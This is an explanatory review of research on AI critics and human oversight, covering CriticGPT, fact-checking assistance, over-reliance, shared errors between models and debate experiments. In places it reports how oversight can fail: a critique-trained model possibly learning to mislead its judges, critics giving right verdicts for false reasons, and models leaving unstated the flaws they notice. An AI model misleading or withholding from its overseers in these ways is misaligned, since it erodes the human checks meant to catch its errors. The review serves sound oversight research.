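Both experiments mainly measured the flaws that people wrote down. A developer who uses critiques in training needs people's verdicts to become more accurate, and needs those verdicts to improve the model. Finding more flaws doesn't guarantee either. A labeler might add three minor complaints about a summary and still prefer it to a worse one, or might report a serious flaw that a good answer doesn't have.

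Saunders and colleagues first asked people to compare answers with the help of critiques, and scored their verdicts against the combined judgment of five unaided people. Critiques written by people improved accuracy significantly, while model-written critiques produced only small improvements that could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped this design because it needed so much labeling. The scoring may partly explain the small improvements, because a person who acts on a critique that reveals a flaw all five unaided people missed can be marked wrong.

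McAleese and colleagues had a better standard for judging correctness, because they used programming contest problems with tests that a correct solution must pass. They showed contractors one solution that passed and one that failed, with a critique of each, and asked which was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and couldn't run the code. The results were "broadly negative", with a small improvement that wasn't statistically significant.

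McAleese and colleagues suspect that the problems were too hard for the critic. They had to sample many solutions from ChatGPT to get correct ones, but they sampled only one critique of each solution, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs. The critic was also an early version, and the contractors had much less opportunity to check than in the main experiment, where they could run the code and usually took more than twice as long. It isn't clear how much each of these things mattered, so critiques might still improve verdicts under other conditions. But the result shows that a critic can help people write fuller reviews of everyday code and still be little use when they have to choose between two difficult programs.

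Neither paper trained a model on verdicts people reached with a critique. McAleese and colleagues say that the ideal test would compare models trained with and without this help, but that it was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models. They also note a reason this may not hold, which is that critiques may remove some human biases but add new ones, and consistent biases in the ratings could make the model worse. For example, if a critic flagged missing error messages in every program, raters might start to reward programs full of error messages, whether or not the programs worked.

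### Which kinds of help cause over-reliance

The newer studies compare people's verdicts with known answers, so they can separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. When the AI is wrong, people who do worse with its help than without it are over-relying on it.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed of these studies, tested ten conditions at Google DeepMind, with different people in each. Participants judged whether sentences from Google's Gemini were accurate. The researchers' AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. Because the output had separate parts, they could show participants some and hide others.

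Their main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure. It was right about only 60% of them.

| What people saw | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct (no clear change) |
| The above, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% correct | Clearly worse than no help |
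| The above, with a confidence score | 84% correct | Clearly worse than no help |
| Opposing cases for "accurate" and "inaccurate" | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped people more when the fact-checker was right, but misled them when it was wrong. People over-relied on the output even though they had read several warnings that it might be misleading.

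The two opposing cases resemble a one-turn debate. They neither misled nor helped people, and Jain and colleagues think people may have ignored them. This condition had twice as much text as the next longest, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

A typical critique more closely resembles the forms of help that misled people, because it gives a conclusion and the reasons for it. The results suggest that a critic should also give the judge something to check, and perhaps leave out the conclusion. In the file-access example, the critic could tell the programmer to try the path /safedir_old/passwords.txt instead of saying that the test is insecure. This extrapolates from fact-checking, and code reviewers might behave differently. *Confirmation bias* tested another way to encourage checking, in which GPT-4 gave people guidance on how to research its claims.

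Even with help, people didn't beat the AI fact-checker across all 1,918 sentences in the study. Jain and colleagues got their best result by accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise using the majority verdict of people who had seen the search results and quotations. This method was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. They chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so accuracy might be slightly lower on new sentences.

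### Why average accuracy can hide missed errors

Two studies from 2026 tested whether people do better when they see several possible answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had low confidence, with a short explanation of each answer. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could have been chance. People tended to focus on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

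Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to prevent this by showing three candidate answers in random order, without the model's confidence. Their study is much larger, with 416 people and 3,957 items on subjects such as factual accuracy, deception by AI systems and unsafe plans. They took the most common answer among three people as the human verdict and compared it with that of a standalone model.

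On items that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time unaided and 20.6% of the time when they saw Sonnet's three candidates. Their overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7%. A second method split each task into parts and filled in the answers that Google's Gemini was confident about. On items that Gemini got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while their overall accuracy rose to 64.5%. Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so other differences between the conditions may explain some of the change.

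People also did badly when one of the three candidates was correct but the model's favourite was wrong. Among those who chose a listed candidate, only 11% chose the correct one on questions about deception and 16% on questions about values, while choosing at random would have given at least 33%. People couldn't see which answer the model preferred, so the wrong answers themselves must have been more convincing. On unsafe plans, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with the second method, but it rose on safe plans, which means people became more willing to approve both safe and unsafe plans.

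Whether an AI's candidate answers raise people's average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items. Its candidate answers raised people's accuracy by 7.3 points on those items and lowered it by 16.1 points on the rest, for a net loss of 0.8 points (0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8). If those two effects stayed the same, candidate answers from an AI that was right about 69% of the time would have no net effect. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would add about six points to average accuracy, even though people would catch far fewer of the AI's errors than they would unaided.

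This may be partly why *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found a benefit overall. A court can issue a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, and the study's assistant recommended a finding on each legal requirement. The assistant was more accurate than unaided people on every requirement. People followed some of its wrong recommendations, but they gained more from the correct ones. That is a good outcome if the aim is to process cases accurately, but the cases where the AI was wrong matter most if the aim is to catch its mistakes.

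People who trust an AI's answers too much accept wrong ones, but people who trust its critiques too much might reject sound answers, because a critique points out problems with the answer. They might also accept wrong answers when a critique contains only trivial points, because they may assume the critic would have mentioned anything worse. A study of critiques would have to report both kinds of error to show which is more common.

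Help can also address the wrong question. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to divide questions into smaller parts for people to work on. This seemed to help on some factual and reading questions but not at all on the three tests of deception. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the parts covered whether the gardening advice was right but not whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A critic could make the same mistake by criticizing the details of an answer whose whole purpose is suspect.

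The effect of help also changes as people get better at the task. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters after more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the sentences where the fact-checker was unsure. The full output, including its reasoning, verdict and confidence score, now made people significantly less accurate overall than having no help. A developer who tests a critic on new raters and then keeps using it for months could therefore end up with worse ratings than without it.

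## What makes a critic good: errors found, false alarms and flaws left unsaid

In an invented example, a critic reviews 1,000 answers, 200 of them flawed. It names a real flaw in 80% of the flawed answers and raises no objection to the other 20%. It also raises a false objection to 30% of the sound answers. The judge therefore receives 160 real objections and 240 false ones.

A careful judge who accepts 90% of the real objections and 10% of the false ones rejects 144 flawed answers and 24 sound ones, so six out of seven rejections are right. A credulous judge who uses the same critic but accepts 90% of both kinds of objection also rejects 144 flawed answers, but rejects 216 sound ones too, so only two out of five rejections are right.

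Now suppose the developer retrains the critic so that it finds flaws in 90% of the flawed answers but raises false objections to 50% of the sound ones. Both judges then reject 18 more flawed answers, but the careful judge rejects 16 more sound ones while the credulous judge rejects 144 more. So we can't tell whether the new critic is an improvement until we know who will read its critiques.

A critic's usefulness also depends on how often the answers are wrong. False alarms that were tolerable with a weak model may become a nuisance as the model improves. If it improves until only 20 of the 1,000 answers are flawed, the original critic raises 16 real objections and 294 false ones. Even the careful judge then rejects about 14 flawed answers and 29 sound ones.

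### Training a critic on planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT in much the same way as OpenAI trained ChatGPT, except that most of the training data began with sabotage:

1. A contractor edits a program written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the program to check that it misses the bug at least one time in three.
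3. The contractor compares four critiques of the program. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own description of the bug.
4. The researchers train a reward model to predict these rankings.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic so that its critiques score highly with the reward model.

The researchers didn't strictly enforce the one-in-three rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also twice updated the critic that contractors had to beat.

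The planted bugs made the rankings more reliable. A contractor comparing two critiques of an ordinary program might find that one makes an obscure claim about a library she has never used and the other complains about variable names. She has to work out whether the claim is true and whether both critiques missed something worse, and she may just choose the one that reads better. If somebody has planted a bug and described it, she knows at least one serious flaw in the program. Contractors agreed with each other much more about whether a critique mentioned a particular bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better overall. Many ordinary programs have no serious bug, so comparing critiques of them teaches the critic little.

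Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse, even on naturally occurring bugs, although GPT-4 rather than people did the rating in that comparison. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the noisier rankings produced a worse reward model. They also made a rough estimate that, to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT without the special training, ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computing power in pre-training (the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text).

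A critic trained this way, however, learns to look for the kinds of bug that contractors think of planting. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found an even sharper contrast between planted and natural errors in models that write out their reasoning before answering. A model could still reach the right final answer after researchers inserted an error into its reasoning, but it recovered from its own errors less than 2% of the time. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a model's own errors are the ones it failed to notice while writing. But those are also the errors an overseer most needs a critic to find, so a test with planted errors can make a critic look better than it is.

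### Longer critiques and false claims

CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quotation from the program, which McAleese and colleagues call a highlight. Without a search procedure, the trained critic wrote precise critiques with few highlights, and on naturally occurring bugs it could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers therefore added one, Force Sampling Beam Search, that makes the critic highlight more passages.

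The procedure forces the model to begin a highlight and samples four ways of continuing. It keeps the two that the reward model scores best, cuts off their endings, and forces each to begin another highlight. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques, four from the first round and eight from each of the other three. The procedure picks the candidate with the highest value of

reward model score + length modifier × number of highlights.

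Suppose one candidate critique has two highlights and a reward model score of 1.0, and another has five highlights and a score of 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9, but raising the modifier to 0.3 makes the longer one win by 1.9 to 1.6. So a developer can get longer or shorter critiques by changing one number, without retraining the critic.

McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced an average of two to five highlights. Longer critiques were more likely to cover every serious problem, but also more likely to contain a hallucinated bug or a nitpick. For example, CriticGPT's review of the file-access function contains both the correct comment about startswith() and an objection that the function opens files only for reading, although the user never asked to write to them.

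When McAleese and colleagues applied the same search to ordinary ChatGPT, its critiques became more comprehensive but never very precise. So the training gave CriticGPT better trade-offs between comprehensiveness and precision, and the length modifier only chooses among them. The researchers don't know which setting is best for collecting training data, because they would have to repeat the whole process at each setting to find out. In the invented example above, the careful judge could handle many more highlights than the credulous one.

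Later models still face this trade-off. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could spot planted errors in legal citations. The models caught nearly all the citations to the wrong case. The hardest errors to catch were citations to the right case but the wrong passage. Models caught only 37% to 61% of those in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs, often accepting a passage because it was on the same topic. Telling models to work from the cited page raised recall, but it also made them flag more valid citations. No model had both high recall on the hardest errors and few false alarms.

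False alarms are also hard to count, because an answer that a dataset marks as correct may have a flaw that nobody has noticed. A critic that points out the flaw would be scored as raising a false alarm. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models that handle images notice flawed inputs. Some of the supposedly valid items turned out to contain ambiguities or contradictions, so the researchers kept only those that two validators had approved.

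### Flaws that the critic doesn't state

To measure how often a model recognizes a bad answer but can't say what is wrong with it, Saunders and colleagues compared the same model's ability to write answers, tell whether an answer is flawed, and state the flaw. They put all three abilities on one scale by asking how good an answer each could produce.

- Generation: sample one answer and use it.
- Discrimination: sample two answers and use the one that the model considers less likely to be flawed.
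- Critique: sample two answers, have the model criticize each, and use the one whose critique a person considers less damaging. An invalid critique counts as doing no damage.

In best-of-2 selection, a judge picks the better of two answers. Against the model's ordinary answers, a random pick would win half the time and a perfect pick at most 75% of the time. The discriminator-critique gap is how much better the answers chosen by discrimination are than those chosen by critique. It measures how much of the model's ability to recognize bad answers doesn't reach the judge through its critiques. The other two gaps compare each method of choosing with generation. Both were positive except on tasks that a model couldn't do at all, so even a single critique of each answer helped people pick better ones.

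The researchers measured the gaps on summaries and on synthetic tasks in which a program could check both answers and critiques.

| Task | What a critique has to state | Discriminator-critique gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize one aspect of a text | Any flaw in the summary | Positive |
| 3-SAT: make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false | A clause of the formula that isn't true | Positive |
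| Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| RACE: answer two multiple-choice questions about a passage | Which answer is wrong, and the right one | Negative |

The result on 3-SAT is a little surprising, because naming a clause takes no skill with words. The model could apparently detect, to some degree, that its settings were wrong, but it couldn't find the clause they broke. So a model may leave a flaw unstated because it hasn't located the flaw or because it can't put it into words.

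The negative gaps probably arose because a program checked the model's critiques but not the discriminator's guesses, so they needn't mean that a model can state flaws it doesn't know about. If the model claims that 505579 + 900050 is 1505629, and a critique says that the sixth digit from the right should be 4, the program confirms the critique, but it would reject a bad guess. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the negative gaps would disappear if the model had to judge its own critiques, but they didn't test this. They also point out that having a person check each critique is an advantage of using critiques, so the gaps aren't just measurement error.

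On summaries, the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Showing people eight critiques of each answer worked better than showing them one, but still seemed to fall short of discrimination. Some of the gap may be impossible to close. A discriminator might recognize the writing style of a labeler whose summaries are often poor, and rate a summary lower without finding any flaw in it. Its rating would often be right, but it would have no flaw to point out to the judge.

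McAleese and colleagues had a different problem when they looked for the same gap in code. They trained discriminators to tell whether somebody had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the best discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The discriminator was missing bugs that the critics could find, so it couldn't measure everything the model knew. The researchers left the question to future work.

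Examining a model's internal activity may be a better way to find out whether it detected a flaw that it didn't mention. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* found that this activity differed systematically between runs with an inserted error and runs with correct reasoning. The difference could in principle expose such flaws, though the evidence comes from inserted errors.

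An unstated flaw is a serious problem for oversight because the judge usually takes silence as a good sign. A model that critiques its own answers may write one it could have recognized as bad, fail to say why it is bad, and get the judge's approval. Saunders and colleagues warn, in an argument they call highly speculative, that a model trained on critiques would learn to mislead people if it could write better answers than its critiques could defend. A developer could still use the discriminator's score to choose which answers to check more closely.

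Critiques can also reveal flaws that a discriminator trained on people's labels would miss. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. People would label vulnerable programs as safe, and the discriminator would learn to do the same. A critic that had learned what kinds of objection people can confirm might still point out the vulnerability, and a person could then check it.

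A critic that can't name an error may still have something useful to report. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires every critique to include a witness, meaning whatever the judge needs to check the claim within a fixed budget. For an incorrect answer, the witness could be a counterexample or a failing test, such as the path /safedir_old/passwords.txt. A critic may also claim that an answer is too obscure to verify and point to a step given without justification, so that the judge has a specific gap to examine.

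We still don't know how often current models notice flaws without mentioning them. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models requests for recommendations that rested on a faulty premise. The models objected to only about half, but when they did object, they usually identified the problem and responded sensibly. On a subset with matched sound requests, they objected to just 0.55% of the sound ones. *RPCBench* concludes that detection is the main bottleneck. But it judged detection by what the models wrote, so a model that noticed the faulty premise and politely went along with it would count as having missed it.

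### Whether critics keep up with better answers

A larger model should be a better critic, but its answers should also be harder to criticize. Saunders and colleagues measured both effects by having five models of different capability criticize their own summaries. Fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries had no flaw that labelers could find, compared with more than 30% of the best models' summaries. The larger models' critiques of their own work were still helpful more often, even when the researchers counted only summaries in which a labeler had found a flaw. In this experiment, the improvement in critiquing more than made up for the added difficulty of finding flaws.

 

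We can't safely assume this trend will continue. Saunders and colleagues found it less clear on the synthetic tasks, and say they have no strong reason to think it is fundamental. They trained their models only to imitate people's answers and critiques, and don't know whether the trend would hold with reinforcement learning. Labelers also decided which critiques were helpful, so flaws that people couldn't recognize didn't count.

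Critics have struggled on hard problems. *RealCritic* (2025) gave models only wrong solutions and scored their critiques by whether the corrected solution was right. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, fixed 85% of the wrong solutions to school-level word problems but only 19% of those to olympiad problems. These scores partly measure how well a model solves problems, since a model that solves the problem from scratch can correct a solution without finding the mistake in it.

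### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Newer critics reason at length before they give a verdict. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) noticed that ordinary models tended to repeat the reasoning of a mathematical solution and then agree with it. They had a large model criticize each step of a solution, then criticize its own critique or check the step in another way. They kept the cases where the final verdicts matched human labels, merged the two rounds into about 4,500 long critiques, and trained a much smaller model to imitate them. They then trained the smaller model further with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one.

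On one set of human-labeled solutions, PRM800K, the results were as follows.

| Critic | Flawed solutions in which it located the first wrong step | Sound solutions it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 15.2% | 81.7% |
| After imitation | 35.0% | 76.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 49.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 84.3% |

Across six test sets, the small model's average score rose from 34.1 to 54.1 and then to 67.1, compared with 58.2 for GPT-4o. The score is the harmonic mean of the two columns, not the macro-F1 defined earlier. Most of the gain came from finding more errors, and false alarms rose only modestly on PRM800K. But the trained critic still failed to locate the error in half of that set's flawed solutions.

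Yang and colleagues also had a model revise each of its solutions that the critic rejected, so the model acted rather like the credulous judge. With the untrained critic, revision corrected 0.8% of all solutions but turned 2.6% from correct to incorrect, so accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. With the trained critic, it corrected 4.6% and made 1.4% incorrect, and accuracy rose to 77.2%.

Rewarding a critic for correct verdicts doesn't ensure that its reasons are sound, and one of the paper's showcase critiques gives a bad reason. The problem is to find the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. If the first integer is x and the sum is y², then 4x + 12 = y². The solution claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The trained critic objects that this is too strong and that y only has to be even.

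The claim is true. Because x is even, y² leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 8, so y can't be a multiple of 4. It must be 2 more than a multiple of 4, which makes both y − 2 and y + 2 divisible by 4. The critic's condition would allow y = 4, but then x would be 1, which is odd. The critic could fairly have objected that the solution doesn't justify its claim, but a judge who relied on the reason it gave would believe something false.

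*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes the same weakness in training critics of mathematical proofs. A critic can earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score even if the problems it reports don't exist. The paper adds a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems are real and justify the score, and includes its assessment in the critic's reward. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) extends the method to critics of images, and gets better results when the critic marks the faulty area with a box than when it describes the fault in words. *CAPE* (2025) reports that meta-verification reduced hallucinated issues from 19% to 4%, though that is a single result from one system.

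Training on verdicts can also make the written critique worse. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports that critics sometimes began to repeat phrases, interrupt themselves or give abrupt verdicts with little justification, though they still occasionally reached the right verdict. The researchers added another model to catch such outputs so that training wouldn't reward them.

Checking a critic's objections can remove false ones, but it can't add those the critic never raised. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) deals with missed errors by running its critic eight times on each proof and accepting the proof only if all eight runs approve. Together with a meta-verification reward, this gave an F1 of 82.1, well above a strong configuration of GPT-5.5. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of catching a particular error and a 5% chance of objecting to a sound proof. If the runs are independent, eight of them catch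 the error 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸) but also reject 34% of sound proofs (1 − 0.95⁸). If the runs all miss the same errors, the extra seven add false alarms and catch almost no additional errors.

### Shared blind spots

An error is especially likely to slip through if the critic would have made it too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Simple agreement is misleading here, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

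CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA is 0 if two models agree only as much as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 if they agree completely. The full version uses the probabilities the models give each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and the second model would be wrong on 20% of the questions the first got wrong. If they actually agree 84% of the time, CAPA is 0.5, and the second model is wrong on 60% of those questions. The second model is then a much less useful check on the first, even though each model's accuracy is still 80%.

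Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers. The errors of the more accurate models were more alike. Question difficulty didn't seem to explain much of this.

The researchers also had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked the less accurate model higher.

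This evidence about critics is indirect, because the study didn't test written critiques. It is also correlational, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also changing its abilities. A critic may also recognize a mistake it would have made, because recognizing an error is often easier than avoiding it. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) comes closer to a direct test by having models look for errors in reasoning about audio recordings. Most models did worse on their own reasoning than on other models'.

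Choosing a critic from a different developer should help with errors that are peculiar to one model. Even so, it wouldn't make the critic independent, because Goel and colleagues found that models from different developers increasingly make the same errors. A developer could test a prospective critic by collecting answers that the author model got wrong and checking how many of those errors the critic finds. The critic's average score on other models' mistakes could greatly overstate how well it finds the author model's errors.

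## Experiments with human judges: one exchange compared with several

The main argument for continuing an exchange after the first critique is that a reply can expose a false objection. Researchers testing longer exchanges on people have mostly used debates over two rival answers, not critiques of a single answer. Some of these debates helped the judges and others didn't, but the experiments differed in much more than the number of turns.

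### Two null results on science fiction stories

In their one-turn debates, Parrish and colleagues gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Judges saw either the story alone, the story with quotations the writers had chosen to support each answer, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the quotations but no arguments, so the quotations helped but adding the arguments did not.

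The judges may hardly have read the arguments. Two arguments could run to 1,000 characters, or about 170 words, which most people need well over half a minute to read. But the median time was only 3 seconds longer with the arguments (57 seconds) than without them (54 seconds), so judges either skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the story. The 90-second limit doesn't fully explain this, because most judges answered before it ran out, and pilot tests with limits of 60 to 120 seconds gave similar accuracy. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments. Judges who said they had read the arguments did no better than judges who said they had ignored them.

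For the follow-up, Parrish and colleagues hired writers to rebut each original argument and add further quotations. They also chose judges more carefully, keeping the 16 best performers from a trial with 32 people, and allowed up to five minutes for each verdict. Judges gave a verdict after each of the two rounds. In the comparison condition, they had the story and the quotations but no arguments.

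Judges could also abstain. At first, the payments made it worth answering if a judge was at least 60% sure. Parrish and colleagues later raised this threshold to 75% because the judges had been more confident than expected.

| Needed to be this sure to answer | What judges had besides the story | Correct, first verdict | Correct, second verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Quotations | 74.8% | 74.8% |
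| 60% | Quotations and arguments | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| 75% | Quotations | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| 75% | Quotations and arguments | 60.6% | 64.7% |

The figures in the lower half are smaller mainly because judges abstained more often. In all four comparisons, judges with arguments were two or three points behind judges without them. Adding counter-arguments barely changed the gap, which went from 2.0 points to 2.6 with the lower threshold and from 2.7 to 2.0 with the higher one. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with so few judges, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

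One example, which Parrish and colleagues picked at random, suggests why a second round might add so little. The question is what an alien ship is mainly concerned with. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The counter-argument to the wrong answer is that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This is a good objection because a judge can check it by scanning the text, but the first-round argument for the right answer already included it. The writer of that argument could see both answers from the start, and so could rebut the wrong one without first reading the opponent's argument.

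### Debates that beat a single adviser

Two later studies, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), found that debate did help judges. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, in which an adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. In both studies, the debaters could read a source text that the judge couldn't.

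Greater skill in the people or models arguing made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found this pattern when comparing human debaters with less skilled AI ones. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

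Suppose a judge accepts a consultant's answer 90% of the time when the answer is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If the consultant is right half the time, the judge is right 65% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4). A more persuasive consultant might raise those acceptance rates to 95% and 80%, and the judge would then be right only 57.5% of the time. In a debate, the side with the right answer also becomes more persuasive, so the extra skill doesn't necessarily give the wrong answer an advantage.

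Several things besides the number of turns could explain why these studies succeeded where the earlier ones failed.

| | The two null results | The two positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Freelance writers; the counter-arguments answered arguments from an existing collection | Hired debaters, some from a university debate team, in one study; language models in the other |
| The judge's access to the text | 90 seconds, or up to five minutes per verdict | None |
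| Quotations | Available with and without the arguments | Verified quotations, which were the judge's only view of the text |
| Judge's task and incentives | Choose an answer for a bonus; in the second study, abstain if unsure | Report a probability in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* |
| Baseline | The story and the same quotations, without arguments | One adviser, wrong half the time |

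The baseline probably matters a great deal. In the experiments with null results, the judge in the comparison condition already had the story and the best evidence for both answers, so the arguments could help only by adding something beyond that evidence. In the experiments with positive results, the judge in a consultancy had evidence from only one adviser, who was wrong half the time. Debate could do better simply because it supplied evidence for both answers, even if neither debater replied to the other. The null results also don't show that rebuttals are useless to a judge who can't see the text, because the judges in those experiments could see it.

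The two-turn experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of an extra turn on people, because each judge gave a verdict both before and after the counter-arguments. By the second verdict, though, judges had also spent more time with the material. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates, but each length used a separately trained set of debaters. It is also a study of how to train debaters, so it provides little evidence about human judges.

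That study also compared one-turn debates with pairs of separate consultancies, which look exactly the same because neither speaker replies to the other. Judges were more accurate when the speakers had trained to win debates than when they had trained as consultants. A speaker who expects an opponent may give the judge more useful arguments, even if the opponent's speech never mentions them. If so, part of the benefit of debate could survive in a single exchange.

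None of these experiments gave people a critique of a fixed answer and tested whether a reply improved their verdicts. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign judges to see the same critique with or without a rebuttal, and give both groups the same amount of time. Researchers have run such comparisons with AI judges, but the results may not hold for people, who get tired, skim, and bring their own opinions.

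### Did longer conversations help people catch the AI's mistakes?

The judges in those debates didn't know which answer the AI favored. People who oversee an AI system in practice usually know, because the system has already given them its answer. They may also expect that answer to be right, and so be tempted to defer to it.

Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. On both, people with the assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than people alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the assistant and asked it for specific facts, so the longer exchange may have helped them catch its mistakes.

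*Confirmation bias* reanalyzed the transcripts and found the opposite pattern on MMLU. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended with a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended with a wrong one. They did best when they sent no messages. Each extra message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a right answer, equivalent to a drop from a 75% chance of being right to a little under 74%. A replication with a stronger model had the same pattern.

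This doesn't show that extra turns do harm, because people chose how long to continue. They probably asked more questions when the problem was hard or the assistant's first answer seemed suspicious. For example, people might send one message on easy questions and get 90% of them right. On hard questions, they might send six messages and get 50% right, up from the 40% they would get without the assistant. Conversation would have helped with the hard questions, but longer conversations would still be associated with lower accuracy. To find out whether extra turns help or hurt, researchers would have to assign conversation lengths at random.

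The reanalysis is more useful for its alternative explanation of why people and the assistant did so well together. People could have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the assistant is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they would get 79% right (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), without the person ever catching a mistake by questioning the assistant. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, the same strategy would raise accuracy by only 1.5 points. The strategy would help less as the assistant improved, and it would never catch an error on a subject the person didn't know.

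This explanation fits QuALITY less well. People had five minutes with each story, too little to read it in full, so they seldom had their own answer. Accuracy was also not significantly related to the length of the conversation. Some of the improvement on those questions may therefore have come from people and the assistant contributing different skills.

### Reading both arguments before chatting

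*Confirmation bias* reports a preliminary experiment that used questions difficult for almost everyone, so that participants could not adopt the strategy of answering only what they knew. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. They knew that GPT-3.5 was usually but not always right, and its own answer was correct on exactly three of the four questions.

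All the participants could chat freely with the model. Before they did, half of them read a one-turn debate in which the model had argued for each option. The results were as follows:

- The model alone was right 75% of the time.
- People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model.
- People who also read the one-turn debates were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model.

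We can't conclude from the last two figures that the debates raised accuracy overall, because the planned test for this was not significant. Neither group did better than someone who accepted all the model's answers would have.

Participants were much less accurate when the model's original answer was wrong. They were right in 72 of those 192 cases (37.5%), whereas their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. In an exploratory comparison, people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

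People who read debates also moved less toward the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The average shift would take a completely uncertain person to about 74% confidence in the model's answer in the group with debates, compared with about 83% in the group without them. Reading the case for the other option seems to have made people less willing to defer to the model, which helps when the model is wrong. But the model was usually right, so their probabilities were less accurate overall.

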